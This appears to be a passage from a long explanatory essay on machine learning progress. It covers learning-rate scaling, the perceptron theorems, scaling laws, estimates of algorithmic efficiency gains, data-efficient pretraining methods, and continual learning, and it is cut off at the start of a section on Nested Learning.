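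The basic reason the best learning rate changes with a network's width is how sums grow. If you add up 256 numbers that are each +1 or −1 at random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 16, the square root of 256. With 8,192 numbers it is about 91. To allow for this, the usual starting weights are divided by the square root of the width. But training pushes many weights in a common direction, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The totals are then 256 and 8,192, and dividing them by the square root of the width still leaves 16 and about 91. The wider network therefore responds almost six times as strongly to the same update. In one test, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between these two widths.

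Maximal update parametrization gives each kind of layer its own scaling rule, so that training updates have a similar effect at any network width. It also corrects a scaling rule in the transformer, which compares queries and keys, both lists of numbers. "Attention Is All You Need" divides the result of each comparison by the square root of the list length, which is right if the numbers are random. Because they are no longer random after training, the new rule divides by the full length. For lists of 64 numbers, that means dividing by 64 instead of 8.

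The largest test used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers tried settings on a model with 40 million weights and copied the best ones to the larger model. The search took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model.

| | New settings, 6.7 billion | Published GPT-3, 6.7 billion | Published GPT-3, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing passages, no examples | 73.5% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
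| Completing passages, several examples | 74.7% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| Choosing sensible endings, no examples | 72.0% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Choosing sensible endings, several examples | 72.4% | 67.3% | 71.3% |

The new model did about as well overall as one twice its size, but two other differences from the original model may have helped. It used a different form of attention, and the researchers' rerun of the old settings, meant as a fair comparison, mistakenly used the original form. The new model also did its arithmetic at higher precision, because training kept breaking down at lower precision. An experiment with the language model BERT is stronger evidence that the settings transfer. The new method lowered BERT's loss from 1.731 to 1.683, while copying settings in the ordinary way made training fail.

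Theory led to μTransfer, a method that tunes settings on a small model and reuses them on a large one, and it explains why settings should carry over between widths. The evidence that they also carry over between depths and training times is only experimental. The theory also doesn't explain why the method saves so much computation. The savings require the best settings to stop changing at a width where the model is still much worse than a large one, and *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why this happens.

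The method may be most useful for testing new ideas, since a better way of learning could look like a failure in a large model just because its settings were wrong. With the correct rules, wider models also reached a lower loss from the same number of tokens, at widths from 256 to 32,768, so the theory helps developers get more from their data by building larger models. Scaling laws serve a related purpose, but researchers found them by fitting them to experiments.

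### When correct theorems misled

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can't do.

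The best-known example is "one or the other, but not both". Let the inputs be 0 or 1, the weights v and w, and the threshold t. The machine must meet four conditions:

- Neither input is on, and the answer is no: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first is on, and the answer is yes: v > t
- Only the second is on, and the answer is yes: w > t
- Both are on, and the answer is no: v + w ≤ t

The second and third conditions give v + w > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so v + w > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No amount of training can therefore find weights that meet all four conditions. Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and the output unit adds the two inputs and subtracts 2 when the extra unit is on. The totals for the four cases are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the right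 answers.

So the theorem is correct but doesn't apply to networks with more layers. Many people nevertheless took the book as a case against all neural networks. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that it left the field with the impression that neural networks were nonsense, though "it didn't actually say that". Minsky and Papert encouraged this reading by writing that they expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", though they presented this as an intuition that others should test.

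Historians dispute how much the book mattered. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in the 1990s that the story of a decisive proof took hold because it suited researchers in symbolic AI, the rival approach, who were then establishing their field and competing for funding. Researchers in 1969 also had no widely known way to train networks with several layers, and their computers were far slower than those of the 1980s, which still limited neural networks. Neural networks might therefore have made little progress even if everyone had read the theorems correctly.

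Today it is easy to make the same mistake by applying Roy and Parbhoo's theorem about language models and causes too broadly. The theorem applies only to networks whose features hardly change in training, much as Minsky and Papert's applied only to a certain kind of perceptron.

### New directions and refinements

Boosting, support vector machines and diffusion models were new directions that people reached through mathematics. In other cases, theory followed engineering. Maximal update parametrization refined networks already in use, and Sutton's theorems came 29 years after Samuel's program.

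Each of the three new directions began after someone had stated the problem exactly. Kearns and Valiant could ask about weak learners because Valiant had defined learning in terms of error rates and probabilities, and Schapire answered their question within a few years. The gap between machine and human learning has not yet been defined this exactly. For theory, explaining exactly which similarities between situations matter to a learner might be a more realistic goal than explaining completely how people learn.

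Work in each of these cases could have started without a theory, whereas nobody could have started on the nuclear bomb without the physics. Samuel needed no theorem, and AdaBoost is short enough that someone might have found it by accident. These cases make it less likely that the field must wait for a theory, although this record, too, leaves out unsolved problems.

A theory of fast learning would probably not close the gap by itself either. Boosting and diffusion each took about five years from the first proof or demonstration to a practical version. The first machine built on a correct theory might produce results no better than the blurry truck from Sohl-Dickstein's diffusion model, and researchers would have to decide whether to keep working on it.

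## How much progress came from a few large ideas

Most of the progress in machine learning may have come from a few large ideas, or from thousands of small refinements. If it came mostly from large ideas, it is more plausible that one more could close much of the gap with human learning. A list of famous breakthroughs doesn't show how much each contributed, so researchers have tried to find out for language models by measuring how much compute each new method saves.

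### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. Researchers find these laws by training many models and fitting curves to the results. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a team at OpenAI found in 2020 that the loss is proportional to C^−0.050, where C is compute. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

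In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a law that treats size and data separately. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because no model can predict every next word. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less data. The OpenAI team had advised spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. Under the DeepMind law, it is best to make the model about 2.8 times as large and use about 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. The losses in the table come from the formula.

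| | Weights | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the weights.

Researchers compare different kinds of improvements by measuring how much compute each one saves. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same loss, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

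### An estimated gain of 22,000 times

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, letting each weight and token count for more in later years. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset.) Compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so it contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

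The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They estimate the transformer's share at 7.2 times, with a range from 3.3 to 46, which leaves a factor of about 3,000 for everything else. On these figures, progress seems to have come from a steady stream of ideas, the largest of which was the transformer.

The statistical estimates may be too high, however. Parker Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that developers with the best algorithms also tend to have the largest datasets, which makes it hard to separate the effects of algorithms and data. His first-pass estimate is that Ho and colleagues' rate of progress is about nine times too high. Because gains compound, a gain of 22,000 times would shrink to about 3 times at a ninth of the rate.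 Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose which method each model uses.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an older version (ablation), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

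Most of the parts made little difference. A newer activation function saved a factor of 1.17, a better way of marking word positions 1.44, and a better placement of normalization 1.87. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes gave a predicted gain of 3.55 times, but the gain lost by reverting all four at once was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues offer the analogy of putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

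They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. At about 10¹⁵ operations, all the changes combined, including the move to transformers, improved efficiency only 7.9 times. Published estimates for other improvements, such as better datasets, raised the total to about 76 times. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

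### Two ideas whose value grew

Most of the missing factor appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The transformer's advantage wasn't a fixed number. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives it as about 6 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times at 10¹⁷, based on an earlier version of the paper. Compute rose by a factor of 100 and the advantage by a factor of 4.7:

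100^(1/3) ≈ 4.6

So the advantage grew with roughly the cube root of compute. The newest version of the paper supports this. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as the 0.39 power of its own compute, or the 0.28 power of the LSTM's. A cube root, which is a power of about 0.33, lies between the two.

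Gains multiply, so the fairest way to compare them is to count how many times each one doubles the value of a unit of compute. The newest version attributes the gains as follows at the scale of a large 2023 training run, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
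| Other changes | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88% of the doublings. Both were engineering insights, which is encouraging for people who hope to find another.

But the gains from both ideas depended on the growth in compute. According to Forethought, an earlier version of the figures puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400 times, but it would have been only 155 times if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all built to one design. The efficiency of the series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A statistical study could easily mistake the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers for a stream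 of new ideas.

### Why a small test can hide a large idea

Suppose a researcher tests two ideas. Idea A always halves the compute needed. Idea B starts out worse than the existing method, but its advantage grows with the cube root of compute.

| Compute | Gain from idea A | Gain from idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁸ operations | 2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ operations | 2 | 50 |

In a test at 10¹⁵ operations, B needs twice as much compute as the existing method, so the researcher would probably drop it and publish A. Gundlach and colleagues accept that there may be ideas like B, which hurt small models and help large ones.

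Chinchilla's correction was nearly such a case. By the formulas Gundlach and colleagues use, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, Steven Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected the mistake until 2022 because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large. Finding it also took many expensive runs.

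Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory therefore has to test each idea at several scales and see how its advantage changes.

Forethought is more hopeful, and argues that a large idea of this kind becomes harder to miss as compute grows. Someone who had never heard of the transformer and built a clumsy one in 2026 might get a 100-fold gain instead of a 1,000-fold one, and would still notice it.

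### How far to trust the numbers

The experiments were small, with final runs of three days on eight graphics cards. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five powers of ten. Over that range, small errors in the slopes cause large errors in the estimate. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485 times instead of 3,360, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860 times. In the version that Gundlach and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, the estimated total gain was 6,930 times, but the share that depends on scale was close to 90% in both versions.

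The comparison may also understate what LSTMs can do, because the field has spent years learning how to train large transformers and nobody has put similar effort into large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the difference. Earlier results are also mixed. One study found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech, while another found little difference between designs on translation.

Forethought thinks the paper may understate the importance of scale. The paper counts mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, as a constant twofold gain. Other studies put the gain at 7 or even 20 times and found that it grows with compute.

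#### Better data

The largest omission is data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, and Ho and colleagues' method can't separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of better text. Beren Millidge, a former neuroscientist who works on AI, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had produced a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. All the recipes were for transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest idea, the transformer itself. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection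 may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text as well.

Byrnes reaches a similar division from a single example. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. A small open project called nanochat now matches it for $73, a saving of about 600 times. Byrnes guesses that this breaks down into 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data:

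6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, add up to less than a 10-fold gain. He calls himself far from an expert on this, but Patel and Han's figure of 3.7-fold is consistent with his claim. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that shared algorithmic improvements contributed only a 7.5-fold gain at the frontier, while compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

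#### Later training

These studies mostly measure pretraining, so they miss the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress in reasoning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since it can't reinforce right answers that a model never produces, but no one has measured how much.

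Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, now thinks that better data and growing gains from a few ideas both explain much of the 22,000-fold improvement, and doubts that either is enough alone. Ho's best guess for current progress across all stages of training is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

### Saving compute is not the same as saving data

A compute-equivalent gain measures savings in compute, not sample efficiency. Chinchilla used compute more efficiently than Gopher by training on more than four times as much text, which is a step backwards if the goal is to learn from as little data as humans do.

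The move from LSTMs to transformers saved data, but by a smaller factor than it saved compute. Gundlach and colleagues used 40 tokens per weight in their scaling experiments. At a fixed ratio like this, doubling the data also doubles the number of weights, which quadruples the compute. A method that cuts compute by a factor of 100 therefore cuts data by a factor of only 10.

The saving is smallest where the comparison with children matters most. A hundred million words is about 133 million tokens. At 40 tokens per weight, the model would have 3.3 million weights, and training would take:

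6 × 3.3 million × 133 million ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations

At that scale, the transformer has about an 8-fold advantage in compute, which is equivalent to about a 3-fold advantage in data. This conversion is rough, because a developer who is short of data would use a larger model and train on the text several times. But a factor of 3 is far smaller than the factor of 100 to 1,000 that seems to separate GPT-2 from children in learning to form questions.

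Measuring progress in compute can also miss the kind of idea that would close the gap with human learning. Suppose a method needs only a thousandth of the data but a thousand times as much compute per token. Its compute-equivalent gain is 1, which counts as no progress. Companies had little reason to pursue such a method while data was plentiful, but this is changing as they run short of new text and turn to data-efficient training.

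### Would someone have found a better method already?

Thousands of people have spent years looking for improvements in machine learning, and a much better way of learning would be extremely valuable. If a simple one existed, surely someone would have found it. Ho raises this doubt about large savings in compute, asking "why haven't we found these innovations already?"

This objection reflects a more general view held by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He thinks progress tends to be gradual because many people compete to improve anything valuable and soon use up the easy gains, so a slightly worse version usually comes before each success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who debated Christiano on the question in 2021, has long thought that a small group might find the crucial insights and get far ahead of everyone else. One argument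 on Yudkowsky's side is that humans can do science and chimpanzees can't, although little evolution separates them. AI Impacts replies in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability, so a sudden gain in it doesn't show that a field will make sudden gains in something it is trying to improve.

#### How rare sudden jumps are

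The research group AI Impacts has also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many more years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, that gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. That is about one large jump per trend every thousand years. The rate for technologies in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, but assumed that only a third of these, or 8% of the technologies, would meet AI Impacts'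 stricter standard.

These figures support Christiano, but they count jumps in performance rather than important ideas. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's win in the ImageNet competition was not a jump of even ten years' progress. The best error rate had fallen from about 28% to 26% in the previous year, so a further drop of about ten percentage points equalled about five years of progress at that rate. The transformer's first translation score was only two points above the previous record. Both ideas transformed the field, but neither would count as a large jump. A new learning method could likewise start with an unremarkable result and become important as others scaled it up.

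*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also describes particular causes for the ten large jumps. Chemical explosives had become only about four times as powerful per unit of weight over a thousand years before nuclear weapons multiplied that power by more than 2,000. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to fly it non-stop. By then they were about four times as fast as ships. A learning method with a similar threshold could produce a jump too.

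Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, but in 1987 researchers found a ceramic that was still superconducting at more than 90. Decades of expert work had missed such materials, in part because the theory had discouraged people from looking.

#### Simple ideas that people overlooked

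AI Impacts considers the argument that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, so finding it would cause a jump. It replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than its survey suggests.

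Byrnes accepts that such jumps are rare but gives examples of ideas that could have come years earlier: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a long search doesn't mean the answer is complicated, since many proofs that took a lot of work to find look elegant in hindsight.

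The suitcase is the weakest of these examples, because few people were working full time on luggage. Machine learning has had far more attention, but most of it has gone to making transformers more efficient and larger. Byrnes thinks the record supports Christiano's view that researchers soon approach the limit of what one approach can do, but the record is weak evidence about approaches they haven't tried. A company may also have found something and kept it secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* reports that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for the same capability, though better private data could explain part of that.

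The strength of the objection depends on how much compute the unknown method needs. If its value becomes clear only at around 10²⁴ operations, the middle estimate for a human lifetime, few people have had a chance to find it. Even Chinchilla used only about 6 × 10²³ in 2022. But Byrnes expects a human-level AI to need no more than a gaming graphics card, even for training, and many thousands of researchers and hobbyists have owned one for years. His best answer is that being able to run experiments with little compute doesn't help people who lack the right concept, as happened with causal inference before Pearl. If so, the field is missing some theory as well as an insight.

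## New learning methods and what they have achieved

If machine learning lacks only an engineering insight, that insight may already be among the methods people are trying. Some of these methods have now been tested, and we can compare the measured results with the gap between machine and human learning.

### Reusing a small amount of text

Developers usually train a model on most of its text only once or a few times. That made sense while text was plentiful, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. The study examined how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Those tokens amount to about 150 million words, within the range a child encounters by age 13.

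Training on the same text repeatedly helped at first, but eventually the models overfitted and got worse on new text. Larger models didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

The first remedy was stronger weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.9999, so a weight that no example reinforces keeps about 90% of its value after 1,000 steps. At 3.2, the setting that worked best for the largest model, the factor is 0.9968 and the weight keeps only about 4%. A quirk that helps with only one passage therefore fades before that passage comes up again in training, while many passages keep reinforcing a pattern they share.

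The second remedy was an ensemble, which means training several models from different random starting weights and averaging their predictions. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct next token. Their losses are 0.51, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.17. The average probability is 0.4, which has a loss of 0.92. Kim and colleagues averaged the models' raw scores instead, which has a similar effect. One theory of why this works is that several clues may point to the right answer, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, but different models learn different clues.

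The table gives the data each recipe saved, compared with a standard recipe that Kim and colleagues had also tuned.

| Recipe | How they got the figure | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion weights, strong decay | Measured | 2.09 times |
| One model of unlimited size, strong decay | Extrapolated | 2.29 times |
| Five models of 1.4 billion weights | Measured | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | Extrapolated | 5.17 times |

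The measured saving of 3.75 is more reliable than the 5.17 people quote, which is the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other fitted curves. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings, so there is some reason to expect them to last on larger datasets.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used an ensemble to generate new text and trained a single small model on that text mixed with the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

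They also continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. The saving in data looks much larger here partly because the comparison model used another team's settings. Smaller batches alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

### Slowrun

In February 2026 the research company Q Labs turned the same question into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants train on 100 million tokens, and the lowest loss on new text wins. One track has almost no limit on time or hardware. On 19 March Q Labs announced that an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion weights each, trained on 100 million tokens, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The entry also used looping, in which the network runs some of its middle layers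 several times before going on to the last ones. This adds computation without adding weights that could memorise the text.

By June the saving had reached about 12.9 times, with a method that Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe in three parts.

1. Training runs in short cycles of two passes through the text. The learning rate starts each cycle high and falls, so the model settles, and the researchers save a snapshot. The next cycle's high learning rate then knocks the model out of that solution and it settles somewhere else. One run yields dozens of different models.
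2. After the first few cycles, the model learns from its previous snapshot as well as from the text. If a sentence ends in "mat", the text supplies only that word. The snapshot might give 40% to "mat", 20% to "floor" and 10% to "rug", which also tells the model which other words would have been reasonable.
3. A short calculation on text that no snapshot has trained on decides how much each snapshot counts in the final average. It often favours snapshots that are mediocre alone but right where the others go wrong.

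With 256 passes in total, this brought the loss to 3.003, compared with 3.048 for an ordinary ensemble with the same number. Without the second part, the loss was 3.028. Further passes helped less. Going from 256 to 960 lowered the loss only to 2.987 and raised the data saving from about 12 times to 12.9 times.

The method started from a theory. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every possible explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can carry this out, and Mandal and colleagues took from it only the idea of averaging over many explanations. Everything they built was an engineering insight by the usual tests, since it combined known techniques and they could judge it by one number. Most insights in the contest have been small. In the track with a one-hour limit, 19 successive improvements lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195,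 each by less than 0.03. In the unlimited track, ensembling lowered the loss by 0.138 in one step.

#### What the saving costs

Q Labs puts one pass through the 100 million tokens at 30 seconds on a machine with eight graphics cards. The record of 19 March took two such machines about 44 hours:

88 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30 seconds ≈ 10,600

So a tenfold saving in data took about 10,000 times as much compute as a single pass. A fairer comparison is with a standard model trained on a billion tokens, which would have ten times the text and, in the usual proportion, ten times the weights. Training it would take about 100 times the compute of the single pass, or 50 minutes. The record still took about 100 times as much compute as that, so its compute-equivalent gain is around 0.01.

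A child's brain may do 40 to 400 times as much computing per word as a large model, and until recently nobody knew how to make a model benefit from that much extra computing. These methods are one way, though they use a lot of compute. If each further tenfold saving in data also took 10,000 times as much compute, a hundredfold saving would take 100 million times the compute of a single pass.

#### How much of the gap is left

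The next table is in powers of ten, so 3 means 1,000. A 5.17-fold saving is 0.7 on this scale, and a 12.9-fold saving is 1.1. The first two rows use the estimates for English yes/no questions and for the words a child has met by age 13. The last row uses Q Labs' own estimate. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at a factor of a million, although its figures (30 trillion tokens for a model, about 200 million for a person) give a factor of 150,000.

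| Estimate of the gap | Whole gap | Left after Kim and colleagues | Left after Mandal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 2 to 3 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Words by age 13 | 4 to 5 | 3.3 to 4.3 | 2.9 to 3.9 |
| Vegesna and colleagues | 6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

On the smallest estimate of the gap, the best method closes between a third and a half of it, and the model would still need 8 to 80 times as much language as a child. On the largest estimate, the method closes less than a fifth of the gap.

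The subtraction assumes that a saving measured by loss would carry over to grammar, which Mandal and colleagues didn't test. Their best system got 80.8% on a set of science questions and 67.7% on a two-choice test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50%. Measured by average score on three such tests, the saving was 16-fold, slightly more than when measured by loss. But none of these tests measures whether a system can hold a conversation, as a six-year-old who has heard a similar number of words can.

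### The same recipe on molecules and DNA

Adam Marblestone questioned copying how people learn because it may suit only the human world. Data-limited training doesn't seem to have that weakness. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied snapshots and looping to molecules written as strings of characters, to DNA and to descriptions of crystals. The established methods in each field needed up to 56 times as much data to match the results for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. On DNA tasks, the paper's model matched one trained on about 800 times as much data.

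These savings are larger than any reported for text, possibly because researchers have worked less on the standard recipes in these fields than on those for language models, leaving more to gain. Satheesh and colleagues removed parts of the recipe one at a time and found that snapshots and looping accounted for most of the gain on molecules. Looping mattered more as the dataset grew, which is encouraging for using it at scale.

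### Far larger networks for the same text

Vegesna and colleagues think the field's models have too few weights for the amount of data they are trained on. Chinchilla's rule gives a model one weight for every 20 training tokens. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as a weight, a person who has encountered 200 million tokens has 500,000 weights per token, ten million times as many as the rule gives.

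Until recently there was no point in building such a network because it would simply have memorised its text. With stronger weight decay and ensembles, larger networks keep improving. Vegesna and colleagues fitted a formula for how the loss depends on the amount of text, the number of weights, the number of passes and the number of models in the ensemble. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, it gives about 7,000 times as many weights as Chinchilla's rule:

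250 billion × 7,000 = 1.75 quadrillion

That much compute is 200 times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The researchers fitted the formula to small datasets and checked their training settings at up to 16 times the compute used in the fit, so the quadrillion figure extrapolates far beyond what they tested. A synapse may also be a poor match for a weight. Still, the proposal shows how scale and insight can be parts of one explanation, since the networks would have to be enormous, but someone first had to find out how to keep them from memorising.

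### Learning music before language

Another way to reduce the amount of text a network needs is to give it a better starting point. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained small GPT-2 models on data other than language, such as piano music, protein sequences, strings from an artificial grammar, and cellular automata (rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule). They then reset the part of the network that represents individual tokens, so that only more general structure could carry over, and trained the models on English, Dutch and Chinese text.

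Training first on music, artificial grammars and the simpler automata helped most. In the best cases, the model reached the same loss with about 60% as many tokens, including the music or grammar tokens. This reduced the tokens needed by a factor of 1.7, or 0.2 powers of ten. The weights also changed less during language training, which suggests they started closer to a good solution.

But the lower loss did not consistently improve results on tests of grammar, reading or knowledge, which changed by around one percentage point in either direction. Sequences of random numbers also lowered the loss a little, so some of the benefit does not come from structure. Extra English text in the first stage worked far better than any of the substitutes. Like the results for the three biases that Yang and colleagues tried, this counts against the idea that a simple prior would make models learn language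 as children do, though a learner with the right prior might be very different from a GPT-2 trained first on piano music.

### Learning without forgetting

Data-limited training does not help with continual learning, because the model's weights are still fixed after training. A network that keeps learning loses old skills and gradually loses the ability to acquire new ones.

The usual answers to catastrophic forgetting are to mix old examples in with the new ones, or to hold important weights near their old values. Take the one-weight model that learned 2 → 4 (w = 2) and must now learn 1 → 5 (w = 5). Adding a penalty for moving away from 2 gives the loss

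(w − 5)² + (w − 2)²

which is smallest at w = 3.5, where the model is wrong about both examples. A large network can do better because other weights are free to change, but every new skill leaves fewer of them. Mixing in old examples works well, at the price of storing the data and training on it again.

#### Continual backpropagation

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues studied the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained an image network on a long series of small tasks. In each task, it had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as two breeds of dog. The network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% by the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers, even though the tasks had not become harder. Many of its units had stopped responding to anything, and others had become near copies of each other.

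A new network learns well because its random weights give gradient descent a variety of features to build on. Continual backpropagation keeps supplying that variety:

1. The algorithm trains the network in the ordinary way.
2. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.2 scores 0.5. One with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 scores only 0.06.
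3. Every so often it replaces a unit with one of the lowest scores. At a rate of one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units gets a new unit every ten steps.
4. The new unit has random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are zero, so at first it changes nothing. The algorithm leaves it alone for a while to give it time to become useful.

Replacing units let the network keep learning new tasks well, even after thousands of them. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise also helped a good deal.

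This is a neat engineering insight, and it solves a problem that any lifelong learner would have. But the experiment measured how well the network learned each new pair of objects, without penalizing it for forgetting earlier pairs. A unit with a low score now may still be necessary for an old task later. The networks were also small ones that processed images or controlled simulated robots.

#### Nested Learning

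*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposes a remedy for forgetting. A transformer has no memory between its temporary context and its fixed weights. The paper compares this to a form of amnesia in which a person remembers the distant past and the present but can't form new lasting memories.

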